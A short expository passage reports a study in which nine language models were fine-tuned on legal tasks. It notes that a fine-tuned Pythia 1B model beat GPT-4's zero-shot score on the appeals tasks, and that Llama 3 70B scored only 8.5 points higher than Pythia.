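
Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on the same labels for the legal tasks. On the appeals tasks, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion weights beat GPT-4's zero-shot score. Llama 3 70B, pre-trained with about 3,000 times as much computation, scored only 8.5 points higher than Pythia. GPT-4 was not among the nine because OpenAI allowed only selected customers to fine-tune it at the time.
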